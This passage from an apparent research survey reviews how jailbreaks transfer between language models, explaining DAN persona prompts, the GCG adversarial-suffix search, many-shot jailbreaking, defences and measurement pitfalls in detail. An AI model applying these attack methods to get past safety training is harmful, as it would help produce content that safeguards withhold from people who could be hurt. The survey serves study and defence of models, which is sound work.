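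Developers have a good deal of control over both failure modes. The training recipe creates a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, but each company decides how to weight the two and which answers to reward. The recipe also makes safety training narrower than pretraining, by an amount each company chooses. *Jailbroken* could not measure these choices because OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose them, and the researchers acknowledged that they had only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. Comparing the companies' efforts would have required at least the amount and variety of safety data behind each model. Without that information, the results are compatible with either a weakness that every developer inherits or one that the two companies had not yet worked hard enough to fix.

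Researchers still use the two failure modes, with some caution. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a "prominent hypothesis" and says that why safeguards fail is still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization again, using combined attacks on a newer model.

### What became of the prompts

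The rates from 2023 are for models that the leading companies have long since replaced. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, tried DAN prompts on a mixture of older and newer models. With one try per request, the prompts succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 11% on GPT-3.5, but only 0.2% on Claude Sonnet 4 and never on GPT-4o. On Meta's models, however, the rate rose from 3% on Llama 2 to 31% on its successor, Llama 3. Evidently, a famous jailbreak can still work on newer models unless the developer keeps defending against it.

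Defending against known personas did not protect models from new ones. Claude v1.3 resisted the popular persona prompts almost completely, but its successor, Claude 2, gave harmful replies to most of the persona prompts that GPT-4 wrote for Shah and colleagues. The two experiments used different questions and judges, so they do not show that Claude got worse. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) found that new persona prompts made with OpenAI's models also reduced refusals by models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. Role-play was still in use in 2026. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from outside testers, the British and American government institutes and published papers. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used techniques including role-play.

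One possible defence is to try to stop the model from changing character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model is behaving like its default assistant, and keeps activity along that direction from falling below its usual range. Unlike blocking known prompts, this does not depend on recognising the prompt's text.

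## 2023: adversarial suffixes found on open models and tried on closed ones

The persona prompts were readable English, written by people or by GPT-4. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the non-profit Center for AI Safety published an automated way to find jailbreaks. It produces an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to a request and that is often meaningless to people. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found such suffixes on open-weight models and then tried them on closed ones. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had already jailbroken Meta's open chatbot when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked.

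### How the search works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a passage gives the probability that the model will write the whole passage. Zou and colleagues chose an opening in which the model agrees to the request, then searched for the suffix that made this opening most likely. The quantity they minimised, called the loss, is

loss = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

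Suppose the opening has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The opening then has a probability of 0.001, and the loss is 6.9. If a suffix raises each probability to 0.9, the opening has a probability of 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.3.

The researchers targeted only the opening of the model's response because a harmful request has many possible answers, and they would have needed a separate target answer for each request. They relied on the tendency of a model that has begun to comply to usually continue, which Wei and colleagues had also described. The opening also had to restate the request, because otherwise the search might have found a suffix that changed the subject and made the model agree to something harmless.

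Zou and colleagues used gradients to guide their choice of tokens, as Wallace and colleagues had for their triggers. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if the input moved slightly towards a different token, but replacing a token is a complete switch, so the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, the gradient might predict that one replacement will lower the loss by 0.8 and another by 0.5, when the first actually raises the loss and the second lowers it by 0.3. Zou and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. They computed the true loss for a random sample of the shortlisted replacements, kept the best one, and repeated the process.

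They called the method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, made its shortlist the same way but considered only one position in the string at a time, while GCG considers all of them. With this small change, GCG made Vicuna write one exact harmful sentence 88% of the time and Llama 2 57% of the time, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt.

The researchers added up the losses for 25 requests to find a suffix that worked on many of them, and also added up the losses for several models to find one that might transfer. Suppose two models each start with a loss of 5. One suffix exploits a quirk of the first model, cutting its loss to 0.5 but leaving the second at 5, for a total of 5.5. Another suffix cuts both losses to 2, for a total of 4. The search selects the second suffix, even though the first is the stronger attack on the first model. A suffix chosen this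 way is more likely to exploit something the source models have in common, so it has a better chance of working on an unfamiliar model that shares it. But the sum can select only for what the source models share, and closely related models may share a good deal that other models lack.

### The transfer experiment

Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on two sizes of Vicuna to produce two suffixes, then added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot, to produce a third. They tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests not used in the search. An uncensored version of Vicuna had written most of these requests, following examples by the researchers. An answer counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, so a wrong or useless answer could still count. Deciding whether an attempt was reasonable sometimes took human judgement.

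| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
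| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In their text, Zou and colleagues give rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5, 53.6% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM 2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. The PaLM 2 and Claude 2 rates match the bottom row of the table, but the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rates are somewhat higher than in that row. The introduction also gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in the results tables that figure appears only for a direct attack on Llama 2.

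The bottom row counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked on it, so no single suffix achieved those rates. The size of the increase depends on how often the suffixes work on the same requests. Two suffixes that each work on 40 of 100 requests would have a combined success rate of 40% if they worked on the same requests, 64% if their successes were independent, and 80% if they never worked on the same request.

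On GPT-4, three of the four suffixes succeeded on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one of the three would work on about 65% of requests (1 − 0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758). At least one of the four worked on only 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the inputs differ in difficulty, though here the overlap is between attacks on a single language model.

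PaLM 2's rates need a further correction. The researchers set the OpenAI and Anthropic models to give the same answer every time and collected one answer per suffix. PaLM 2's answers varied, and they collected eight per suffix and counted a success if any was harmful. Its 66% rate is therefore based on up to 32 answers per request. For a single suffix, the rate was 36.1%, but the share of PaLM 2's answers that were harmful could be anywhere from 4.5%, if each successful request got one harmful answer in eight, to about 36%, if all eight were harmful. The table therefore can't show whether PaLM 2 was easier or harder to jailbreak than GPT-4.

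The row for the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco is the fairest measure of exact transfer, because the same suffix was used throughout, with no selection among suffixes afterwards. It worked on 29% to 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1, which is strong evidence that a suffix found on freely available models can jailbreak a closed one.

The suffixes also worked on open models that the researchers had not used in the search, with success rates close to 100% on several and much lower on ChatGLM. Some of these models split text into tokens differently from Vicuna, so the effect did not depend on a shared vocabulary. On Pythia, however, a plain instruction to begin by agreeing worked almost every time, so there was hardly any refusal for a suffix to overcome, and the high rate there is not evidence of transfer.

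### One suffix, very different rates

One suffix worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 1.8% of requests to Claude 2. The choice of source models accounts for some of the variation. Neither of the two suffixes found using Vicuna alone worked on more than 2.6% of requests to Claude 1, but a third suffix, found using both Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on 37.6%. If the researchers had used only Vicuna, both of Anthropic's models would have looked nearly immune. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the attacker searched on the wrong models. But the third suffix came from a single search, so luck may explain part of the increase.

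The gap between Claude 1 and Claude 2 is harder to attribute to the source models, because the same four suffixes had success rates of 47.9% on the first and 2.1% on the second. Anthropic trained both with constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from its own critiques of whether its answers follow a written set of principles. Kahn (2023), in *Researchers find a way to easily bypass guardrails on OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, pointed out that the method therefore may not explain Claude 2's resistance, and that other steps in its training may be responsible. The two models probably differed in size as well as age, because the one labelled Claude 1 was Claude Instant, from Anthropic's lighter and faster line.

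Another possible explanation is a filter on Claude's chat website, which appeared to screen messages before the model received them. Zou and colleagues thought this might have lowered their success rate, but they found no such filter in Anthropic's programming interface for developers. They probably used that interface for the rates in the table, because they controlled the randomness of Claude's answers, which such interfaces normally allow and chat websites do not. The filter therefore probably had little effect on those rates.

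If Anthropic's training did produce the difference, one developer removed nearly all of this attack's success while keeping the same general approach. That supports the view that each developer's practices matter a great deal. Claude 2 might still have been vulnerable to a direct attack, which only Anthropic had the gradients to run. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that a model can resist transferred attacks without resisting direct ones.

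Claude 2's resistance also depended on the attackers not editing the prompt. With some manual preparation before the suffix, Zou and colleagues got harmful answers from it, although they report no success rate. On GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed and got nearly all of them answered. Success rates for unedited prompts therefore understate what an attacker can do with a little extra work.

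### Copying as a cause of transfer

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's output. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and the resulting model behaves partly like a copy of the original. In research on image classifiers, attacks transfer much better from a distilled copy than from an independent model. The substitute that Papernot and colleagues trained on MetaMind's answers was such a copy. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's output might be why their suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models.

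The suffixes worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and much less often on Claude 2 than on Claude 1. Improved safety training could explain both differences, but the rate on GPT-3.5 could instead be high because Vicuna learned from GPT-3.5 in particular and so resembles it.

The results for the suffixes found on Vicuna alone fit the copying explanation fairly well. These suffixes succeeded about 34% of the time on both OpenAI models and less than 3% of the time on either of Anthropic's. However, they succeeded no more often on GPT-3.5, the model Vicuna imitated, than on GPT-4. They did raise GPT-4's rate slightly less, because it answered more of the plain requests. The result for the suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco fits badly. That suffix worked more often on Claude 1 than on GPT-4, which is hard to explain if transfer depends on resemblance to ChatGPT.

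Kolter, one of the researchers, told Kahn there were several theories for why the attacks transferred, including that many open models had learned from ChatGPT conversations posted online. Kahn noted that success against Bard, Google's chatbot, might point to something else, or might mean that Google had also trained on ChatGPT data, which Google strongly denied. The evidence about Bard was the 66% success rate on PaLM 2, the model behind it. That rate is weak support for either conclusion because it allows 32 answers per request.

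Kolter suspected that the cause lay in language data. Text may contain combinations of characters and words that look like nonsense to people but, as he put it, "genuinely say something to a model". The attacks transferred to Bard and Claude, whose developers probably used quite different training methods, and the paper similarly suggests that such transfer may be expected among any language models trained on similar sources. This is close to Ilyas and colleagues' account of images, except that the shared cause is text rather than pictures.

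Some suffixes may have transferred for a simpler reason. Parts of them were readable and roughly instructed the model to begin its answer by agreeing. Zou and colleagues had the impression that searching over more requests and models made such structure more likely. A readable instruction should work on any model that follows instructions, so this explanation doesn't require copying or obscure patterns in the data. But a plain instruction to begin by agreeing worked only 5.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 and never on Claude or PaLM 2, so the rest of the string must also have contributed.

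To test the copying explanation, Zou and colleagues proposed distilling Claude and GPT-4, as Vicuna had distilled ChatGPT, and checking whether attacks then transferred better. Angell and colleagues later ran controlled distillation experiments with open models. If the explanation is right, a jailbreak that works on two models is weaker evidence of a common cause in how models are trained, because one model may have learned from the other. Copying may also expose the original company's model through no fault in its own safety training, since attackers can practise on the copies.

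### How companies and the press responded

The researchers shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but only earlier the same week, Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told Metz that the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said it was working to make its models more robust. Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails. According to DailyAI's *New study reveals how easy it is to ‘jailbreak’ public AI models*, Google told Insider that the problem was "an issue across LLMs".

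The companies could block particular strings without solving the general problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* reported that they had taken "preliminary measures", though on the day of publication Willison (2023), an independent software developer, got one of the published strings to work on ChatGPT. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues expected some of the strings to stop working but doubted that developers could ever fully fix the weakness, because a decade of research had not stopped similar attacks on image classifiers. They thought such threats might be inevitable given "the very nature of deep learning models". The search could keep producing new strings, so blocking the old ones would leave a developer in much the same position as OpenAI after it blocked the known persona prompts.

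Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked at Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink its guardrails. The Center for AI Safety, where two of the researchers worked, took the results as a sign that many AI systems may share vulnerabilities and that one open model can endanger the others. It also wrote that the suffixes make any model's safety controls fail, which is hard to reconcile with their 2.1% success rate on Claude 2.

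Most readers saw the results as a short list of percentages. Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the 53.6% figure for GPT-4. SC Magazine's *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models* reported "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, although no single suffix in the table exceeded 35% on GPT-4. Kahn mentioned that the 86.6% for GPT-3.5 involved several attacks, but he said the same of an 84% rate on Llama 2, which one suffix had achieved.

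Kahn also considered the findings a serious blow to open-source AI, because attackers had used open models to break closed ones. Kolter and his fellow researcher Fredrikson disagreed, arguing that without open models, academics would not have found the weakness, while governments and well-funded criminals could still build their own models to practise on.

### Suffixes against later models

Zou and colleagues had asked whether developers could train models to resist the suffixes by attacking them during training and teaching them to refuse. The benchmark paper *HarmBench* (2024) tested a version of this, which gave the best resistance to GCG of any defence at the time. Other attacks might still work, as with the hardened image classifier of 2014, but a model's susceptibility to these suffixes depends partly on what its developer chooses to train against.

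Other researchers later had trouble reproducing the 2023 transfer rates. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that Kolter co-wrote, found that success varied with the request, the suffix and the model. The researchers generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions. A language model judged the answers, and in a check it agreed with people 98.65% of the time. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made for other questions worked far more often on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 than on Meta's Llama 3.2.

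Ball and colleagues related these differences to a model's refusal direction, the difference between its average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Questions that activated this direction weakly were easier to jailbreak, and suffixes that pushed the activity further away from it tended to transfer better. How close the new question was in meaning to the original mattered much less.

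Suffixes found on Meta's Llama 3.2 worked better on Alibaba's Qwen than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. This is consistent with a shared refusal mechanism that one developer had made harder to overcome. If the models just shared the same vulnerability, one would expect roughly equal transfer in both directions. However, the result comes from a single pair of small models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

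## 2024: many-shot prompting and the common ability to learn from examples

The 2023 suffixes came from searches on particular models, and many failed on others. In April 2024, Anthropic published a jailbreak that doesn't require such a search. It exploits in-context learning, which every developer wants its models to have.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers first demonstrated this ability in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and are still working out the mechanism. Users rely on in-context learning because showing a model what they want is often easier than describing it.

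### From a few examples to hundreds

Many-shot prompting uses a model's ability to learn from examples to get around its refusal training. The attacker writes a long prompt that is filled with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and ends with the real request, and the model continues the pattern. This is a case of what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives, since continuing the pattern conflicts with refusing.

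Models usually still refuse when a prompt contains only a few examples. Developers made prompts with hundreds of examples possible by enlarging the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the window grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) measured how the attack's success rate changes with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 256. They ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Claude 2.0 was also the judge. Its prompt included about a dozen labelled answers, and it matched human labels on 98% of a test set. The table gives the attack's success rates for four categories of harmful request.

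| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The attack hardly worked with eight examples. With 205 it succeeded on between 39% and 73% of requests, and the rates were still rising.

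### Five models from four developers

To compare developers, Anil and colleagues added OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a small model from Mistral. They left out Google's models because Google did not let outsiders read the probabilities the analysis needed. The test was a yes-or-no questionnaire about psychopathic traits, preceded by examples in which the assistant gave the psychopathic answer. With about 128 examples, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly 100% of the time.

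These results are far more uniform than those for suffixes. But the questionnaire is an easier target, because a nasty answer doesn't give anyone help that the model was trained to withhold. Only Claude 2.0 was tested on harmful requests, both in the main experiment and in a follow-up where many-shot prompting beat the other attacks in the HarmBench benchmark. The paper therefore shows that models from four developers all learn a bad pattern from examples, but not how often the models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral would have answered harmful requests.

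This is technique transfer, because the researchers applied one procedure to each model and did not fit the examples to any source model. The attack can therefore work on several companies' models even if their internal workings differ and none of them learned from another's output. The models only need to share the ability to learn from examples.

### How success grows with the number of examples

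Success rates are a poor measure when an attack almost never works, because a hundred failures look the same whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a million. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a given harmful answer. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

−log P(harmful answer | n examples) = C × n^(−α) + K

n is the number of examples and P is the probability of the answer. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls as n grows, and K is the floor it approaches. A lower value on the left side of the equation means a harmful answer is more likely. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve is a straight line, and C sets its intercept and α its slope.

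The values in the next table are invented, with K set to zero. In the "original" column, C is 8 and α is 0.5. With 16 examples, the formula gives 8 ÷ √16 = 2, so the probability is e^(−2), or about 14%. The other columns show two ways safety training might change the model.

| Examples | Original (C = 8, α = 0.5) | Higher start (C = 16, α = 0.5) | Flatter curve (C = 8, α = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
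| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

At 16 examples the two changes look equally good. But doubling C only forces the attacker to use four times as many examples to regain any given probability, whereas halving α forces the attacker to square the number, from 16 to 256 or from 256 to 65,536. Raising K would also help, since a floor of 3 would keep the probability below 5% however long the prompt. (P is the probability of one exact answer, and a model can express the same harmful content in many ways, so P indicates the trend in the success rate but does not equal it.)

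Harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, gave curves of the same form. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that many-shot prompting and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, a developer might struggle to remove the weakness without damaging in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to learn faster and so needed fewer examples. But in an older family of models, a formula with the same α for every size fitted two standard benchmarks well, so a larger model does not always have a steeper curve.

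### Safety training and the slope of the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve while training models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the starting point, which made a harmful answer to a plain request less likely, but neither reduced the slope, α. They then trained models specifically to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. The starting point rose again, and the slope stayed about the same. Anthropic wrote that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

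If the same holds for every developer, more training of the usual kind only lengthens the prompt an attacker needs. One company's model could look much safer than another's at a given prompt length because its curve starts higher, yet both would fail at some greater length. The weakness would come from an ability and a training method that all the developers share. Anil and colleagues acknowledged that the extra training may be enough if the required prompt exceeds the context window. But developers have been enlarging the window, and combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak can reduce the number of examples needed.

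The training experiments used only Anthropic's models. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check on another company's models in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They treat a model as if it were working out which task the prompt sets. It starts with a prior probability for each task and revises it after every example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting odds of the task being "comply with everything" are one to a million, and that each example doubles them. After 20 examples the odds are about even. If further safety training cuts the starting odds to one to a billion, the attacker needs only about ten more examples to reach the same odds.

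Arora and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and found that post-training had reduced the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learned it from examples. In very small models they trained from scratch, however, enough post-training also suppressed this learning, and larger models needed more of it. The unchanged slope in Anthropic's experiments may therefore partly reflect how much training the models received.

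### A training method that flattened the curve

A year later, Nina Panickssery, who had worked on the Anthropic paper, and Christopher Ackerman reported a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal, including attacks formatted to get past an input filter, and the rest were ordinary exchanges. With the longest prompts tested, the share of inappropriate answers on three sets of harmful requests fell from 45% to 2%, from 29% to 1% and from about 22% to 4%. On two of the three sets, extra examples no longer made a harmful answer more likely.

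The fine-tuned model still learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. This is evidence that a developer can remove the weakness without harming in-context learning. But when language models compared the two models' answers in ordinary conversations, they rated the original model's answers better about 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better about 20% of the time.

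Ackerman and Panickssery thought their method succeeded where Anthropic's had failed because the training data included the reformatted attacks. If so, the slope depends on what a developer puts in its training data and is not determined by the usual training recipe. They also described many-shot jailbreaking as independent of the training regimen, since it worked on several companies' models. But those companies trained their models in broadly similar ways, so the attack's success on them is not evidence that training doesn't matter, and the new result suggests that it does.

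The test covered only one small model and at most 48 examples. On the third set of requests the curve still fell, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would begin to work again with a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, which they considered roughly four times the model's limit. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran models from the same Llama 3.1 family on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token prompt may well fit.

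### Defences that change the prompt

The best defence Anil and colleagues tested was a written warning placed before and after the attack, which required no change to the model's training. It lowered the success rate of 205-example prompts on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%, and the rate also stayed low with shorter attacks. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the attack lowered the rate only to 54%. The researchers did not measure how the warning affected the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

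A company can add this kind of warning, or a classifier that screens prompts, to its service. The attack may then fail on that service even though the underlying model learns from harmful examples as readily as a rival's model does.

Anthropic said it had already added mitigations to its systems and had briefed other AI developers and academic researchers in confidence before publishing. It expected others to discover such a simple attack soon and wanted help fixing it. Any resistance to the attack in rivals' later models may therefore be partly due to this warning.

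### Long prompts on newer models

Two years later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested another defence that changes only the prompt. They report that placing one example of a refusal after the user's request substantially reduced the success of many-shot prompting and related attacks. Their main tests covered Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since there was success to reduce, long prompts evidently still worked on models newer than those in the 2024 paper.

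Chen and colleagues also recorded how the Llama and Qwen models represented a fixed harmful request internally (the numbers that encode it during processing). As the number of harmful examples increased from one to 16, the representation in both models moved steadily away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. This is direct evidence that the examples have a similar effect on models from two developers, though both models were small.

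Their explanation is that each example acts like a small step of fine-tuning on harmful data, even though the parameters stay fixed. The mathematics is an approximation that assumes the steps are small. The explanation also fits the defence imperfectly, because models of this type process each token using only the tokens before it. A refusal placed after the request therefore cannot change how the model has represented the request, and can affect only what the model writes next.

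Kim and colleagues question whether learning from examples explains the attack. On Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, they found that a prompt's length mattered more than what its examples contained. As prompts grew longer, the success rate fell over part of the range before rising again, which a simple power law does not predict. Most of their tests combined the long prompt with an instruction that encouraged harmful answers, so those tests do not isolate the effect of length. The researchers also excluded most commercial models, whose built-in filters would have obscured how the models themselves behaved.

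If prompt length by itself weakens refusals, models from different developers may share the weakness because developers do most of their safety training on short conversations. That would be a case of mismatched generalization, and a developer could reduce the weakness by including much longer prompts in safety training, without interfering with the model's ability to learn from examples.

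## 2024 to 2026: failed replications and the problem of measuring transfer

After the adversarial suffixes of 2023 worked on several companies' closed models, many readers concluded that such strings would work on almost any chat model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models and found that transfer was patchy and often absent. (By "universal" they mean working on every model, not on many requests.)

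### Suffixes on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues ran GCG, the 2023 search method, for up to 24 hours per search. They used 25 harmful requests to make 63 suffixes, three for each of 21 models or groups of models. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labeled the answers as harmful or harmless. They reported how much each suffix increased the share of harmful answers compared with the same requests without a suffix, so a model that answered readily without an attack did not count as jailbroken.

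They first searched for suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, the models that Zou and colleagues had used. Some of the suffixes also worked on MPT, a chat model from MosaicML. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and on the newer of two Starling models, the average increase was zero. The developers of these three families had used preference optimization for safety training. The developers of the other seven models had not, and most of the successful transfers were to those seven, although one of them, OpenChat, also resisted.

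Searching for suffixes directly on the preference-optimized models did not help much. Three suffixes made on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points. Suffixes made on one size of Llama 2 failed on the other. But when a suffix fails on its source model, there is no successful attack to transfer. Many of these failures therefore show that the models resisted GCG, but provide little evidence about whether a strong attack on one would work on another.

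The results do not contradict the 2023 figures. When Meade and colleagues used the original requests and the original judge, which searched for refusal phrases, they got similar attack success rates on four open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The main difference from the 2023 study was that they tested more open models trained to refuse through preference optimization. In the peer-reviewed version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they dropped "universal" from the title and described transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

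### What the difference in training implies

Meade and colleagues also trained their own models, starting from the pretrained network that Meta had used for its Llama 2 chat model. They used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. One model learned from the answers of Meta's chat model, another from ordinary instructions mixed with 2,000 safety examples, and a third from examples that a language model had written under human guidelines.

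These three models looked fairly safe when given plain harmful requests. Averaged over five sets of requests, they gave harmful answers 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of the time, compared with 0% for Meta's chat model and 1% for the newer Starling. But GCG reached high success rates on all three within the first few steps of its search. It was slower and less successful on the two preference-optimized models.

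All three had the same pretraining as Meta's model but were much easier to break, so the difference must come from post-training. Meta's model may have been harder to break because of preference optimization or because it had far more safety training, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

The model that imitated Meta's answers is also relevant to the theory that suffixes transferred in 2023 because Vicuna had copied ChatGPT. It learned the refusals of Meta's model but not its resistance to suffixes. An attack that works on a copy may therefore exploit a weakness that the original lacks.

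These results make it hard to claim that jailbreaks transfer because models share a training paradigm. If that paradigm includes preference optimization, many of the models to which suffixes transferred most easily were not trained that way. If it means any pretraining followed by any safety training, it covers both the resistant and the vulnerable models, so it cannot by itself explain why suffixes work on some and fail on others. Preference optimization does not guarantee resistance either, since OpenAI used it for GPT-3.5, to which the suffixes did transfer. How a developer carries out the training seems to matter at least as much as which methods it uses.

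However, Meade and colleagues tested only attacks that use meaningless strings. A model that resists these may still be vulnerable to a readable request rewritten to be persuasive.

### Images that broke one model at a time

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Developers commonly build one by joining an image encoder to an existing language model. An attacker can make a jailbreak image by using the model's gradients to adjust a picture's pixels. Altered pictures often transferred between image classifiers, and suffixes sometimes transferred between language models, so one might expect jailbreak images to transfer too.

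Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer among more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. They adjusted each image to make the models more likely to give answers that were both harmful and useful across a set of requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers for harmfulness and usefulness.

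They attacked 30 of the models one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was made on in fewer than 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. They then made images against groups of eight models at once, which took about as many steps as attacking one model. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, including on requests not used to make it, but failed on every model outside the group.

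Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between models that were almost the same:

| Relation of the target to the attacked model | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting network, with extra training data | Partial transfer: the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model |
| Same model after three passes through the training data instead of one | Very little transfer: about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
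| Same starting network, but trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |
| Close relative of eight attacked models | Strong transfer, except to the model trained in two stages |

Two more training passes through the same data removed most of an image's effect. Rival companies' models differ by far more than two training passes, so an attacker with only open models would have little chance of using this method to make an image that works on a closed one. The researchers stress that they do not claim transferable images are impossible.

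*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) reports the same problem in models that process images and text together in one network, instead of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. The attached encoder is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. But this evidence is limited, because the only open models with the single-network design were from one family, Chameleon.

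Many of the models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study had more in common than rival companies' models do, including parts and training methods. If a shared recipe were enough for exact transfer, it should have been common among them. Yet every attacked model fell to an image made for it, and safety training did not noticeably slow the attack. This is common susceptibility with almost no transfer. It is compatible with a flaw in how developers build such models, though the flaw would have to take a different form in each model. (Later researchers looked for the reason in how the models represent images internally.)

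### One set of answers, several rates

Disagreements about transfer also arise from how researchers count successes. In an invented example, a researcher tests a jailbreak made on model A against a rival's model B, using 100 harmful requests and collecting five answers to each. For ten requests, one of the five answers gives real help with something harmful. For 50 others, one answer is useless but isn't a refusal, perhaps because the model repeats the question or writes nonsense. The other 440 answers are refusals. The answers that aren't refusals are spread evenly across the five positions, so one comes first for two of the ten requests and ten of the 50.

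| What counts as a success | First answer only | Any of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 12% | 60% |
| Useful harmful answer | 2% | 10% |

The same 500 answers can yield a reported rate of transfer to B of either 60% or 2%, without an arithmetical mistake in either figure. In this example, using the lenient judge multiplies the rate by six and allowing extra tries multiplies it by five, which together account for the 30-fold difference.

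### How judges create or hide transfer

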